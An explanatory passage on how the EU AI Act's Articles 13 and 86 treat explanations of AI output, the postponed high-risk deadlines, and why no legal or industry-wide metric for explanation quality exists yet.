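Article 13 of the EU's binding AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article doesn't require an equivalent figure for the quality of explanations. Seth and Sankarapu cite Article 13 as a reason to develop standard metrics, because compliance is hard to show without them.

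Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It doesn't define "meaningful" by a score.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, which originally had a start date of 2 August 2026. That article is in a different chapter of the Act, but the right it grants depends on the same list of high-risk uses.

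The lack of a legal threshold may be sensible for now. A law that required a minimum score on Pixel-Flipping could allow an explanation method that would fail under Faithfulness Correlation. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for whichever measure the law used. A more modest rule could require developers to publish how they tested their explanations, including the settings they chose and the results for a random baseline.

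Large AI developers haven't set a standard for judging explanations. They publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and competing companies' cards often include results from the same coding or science benchmarks. The cards published in 2026 don't seem to have a common interpretability measure.
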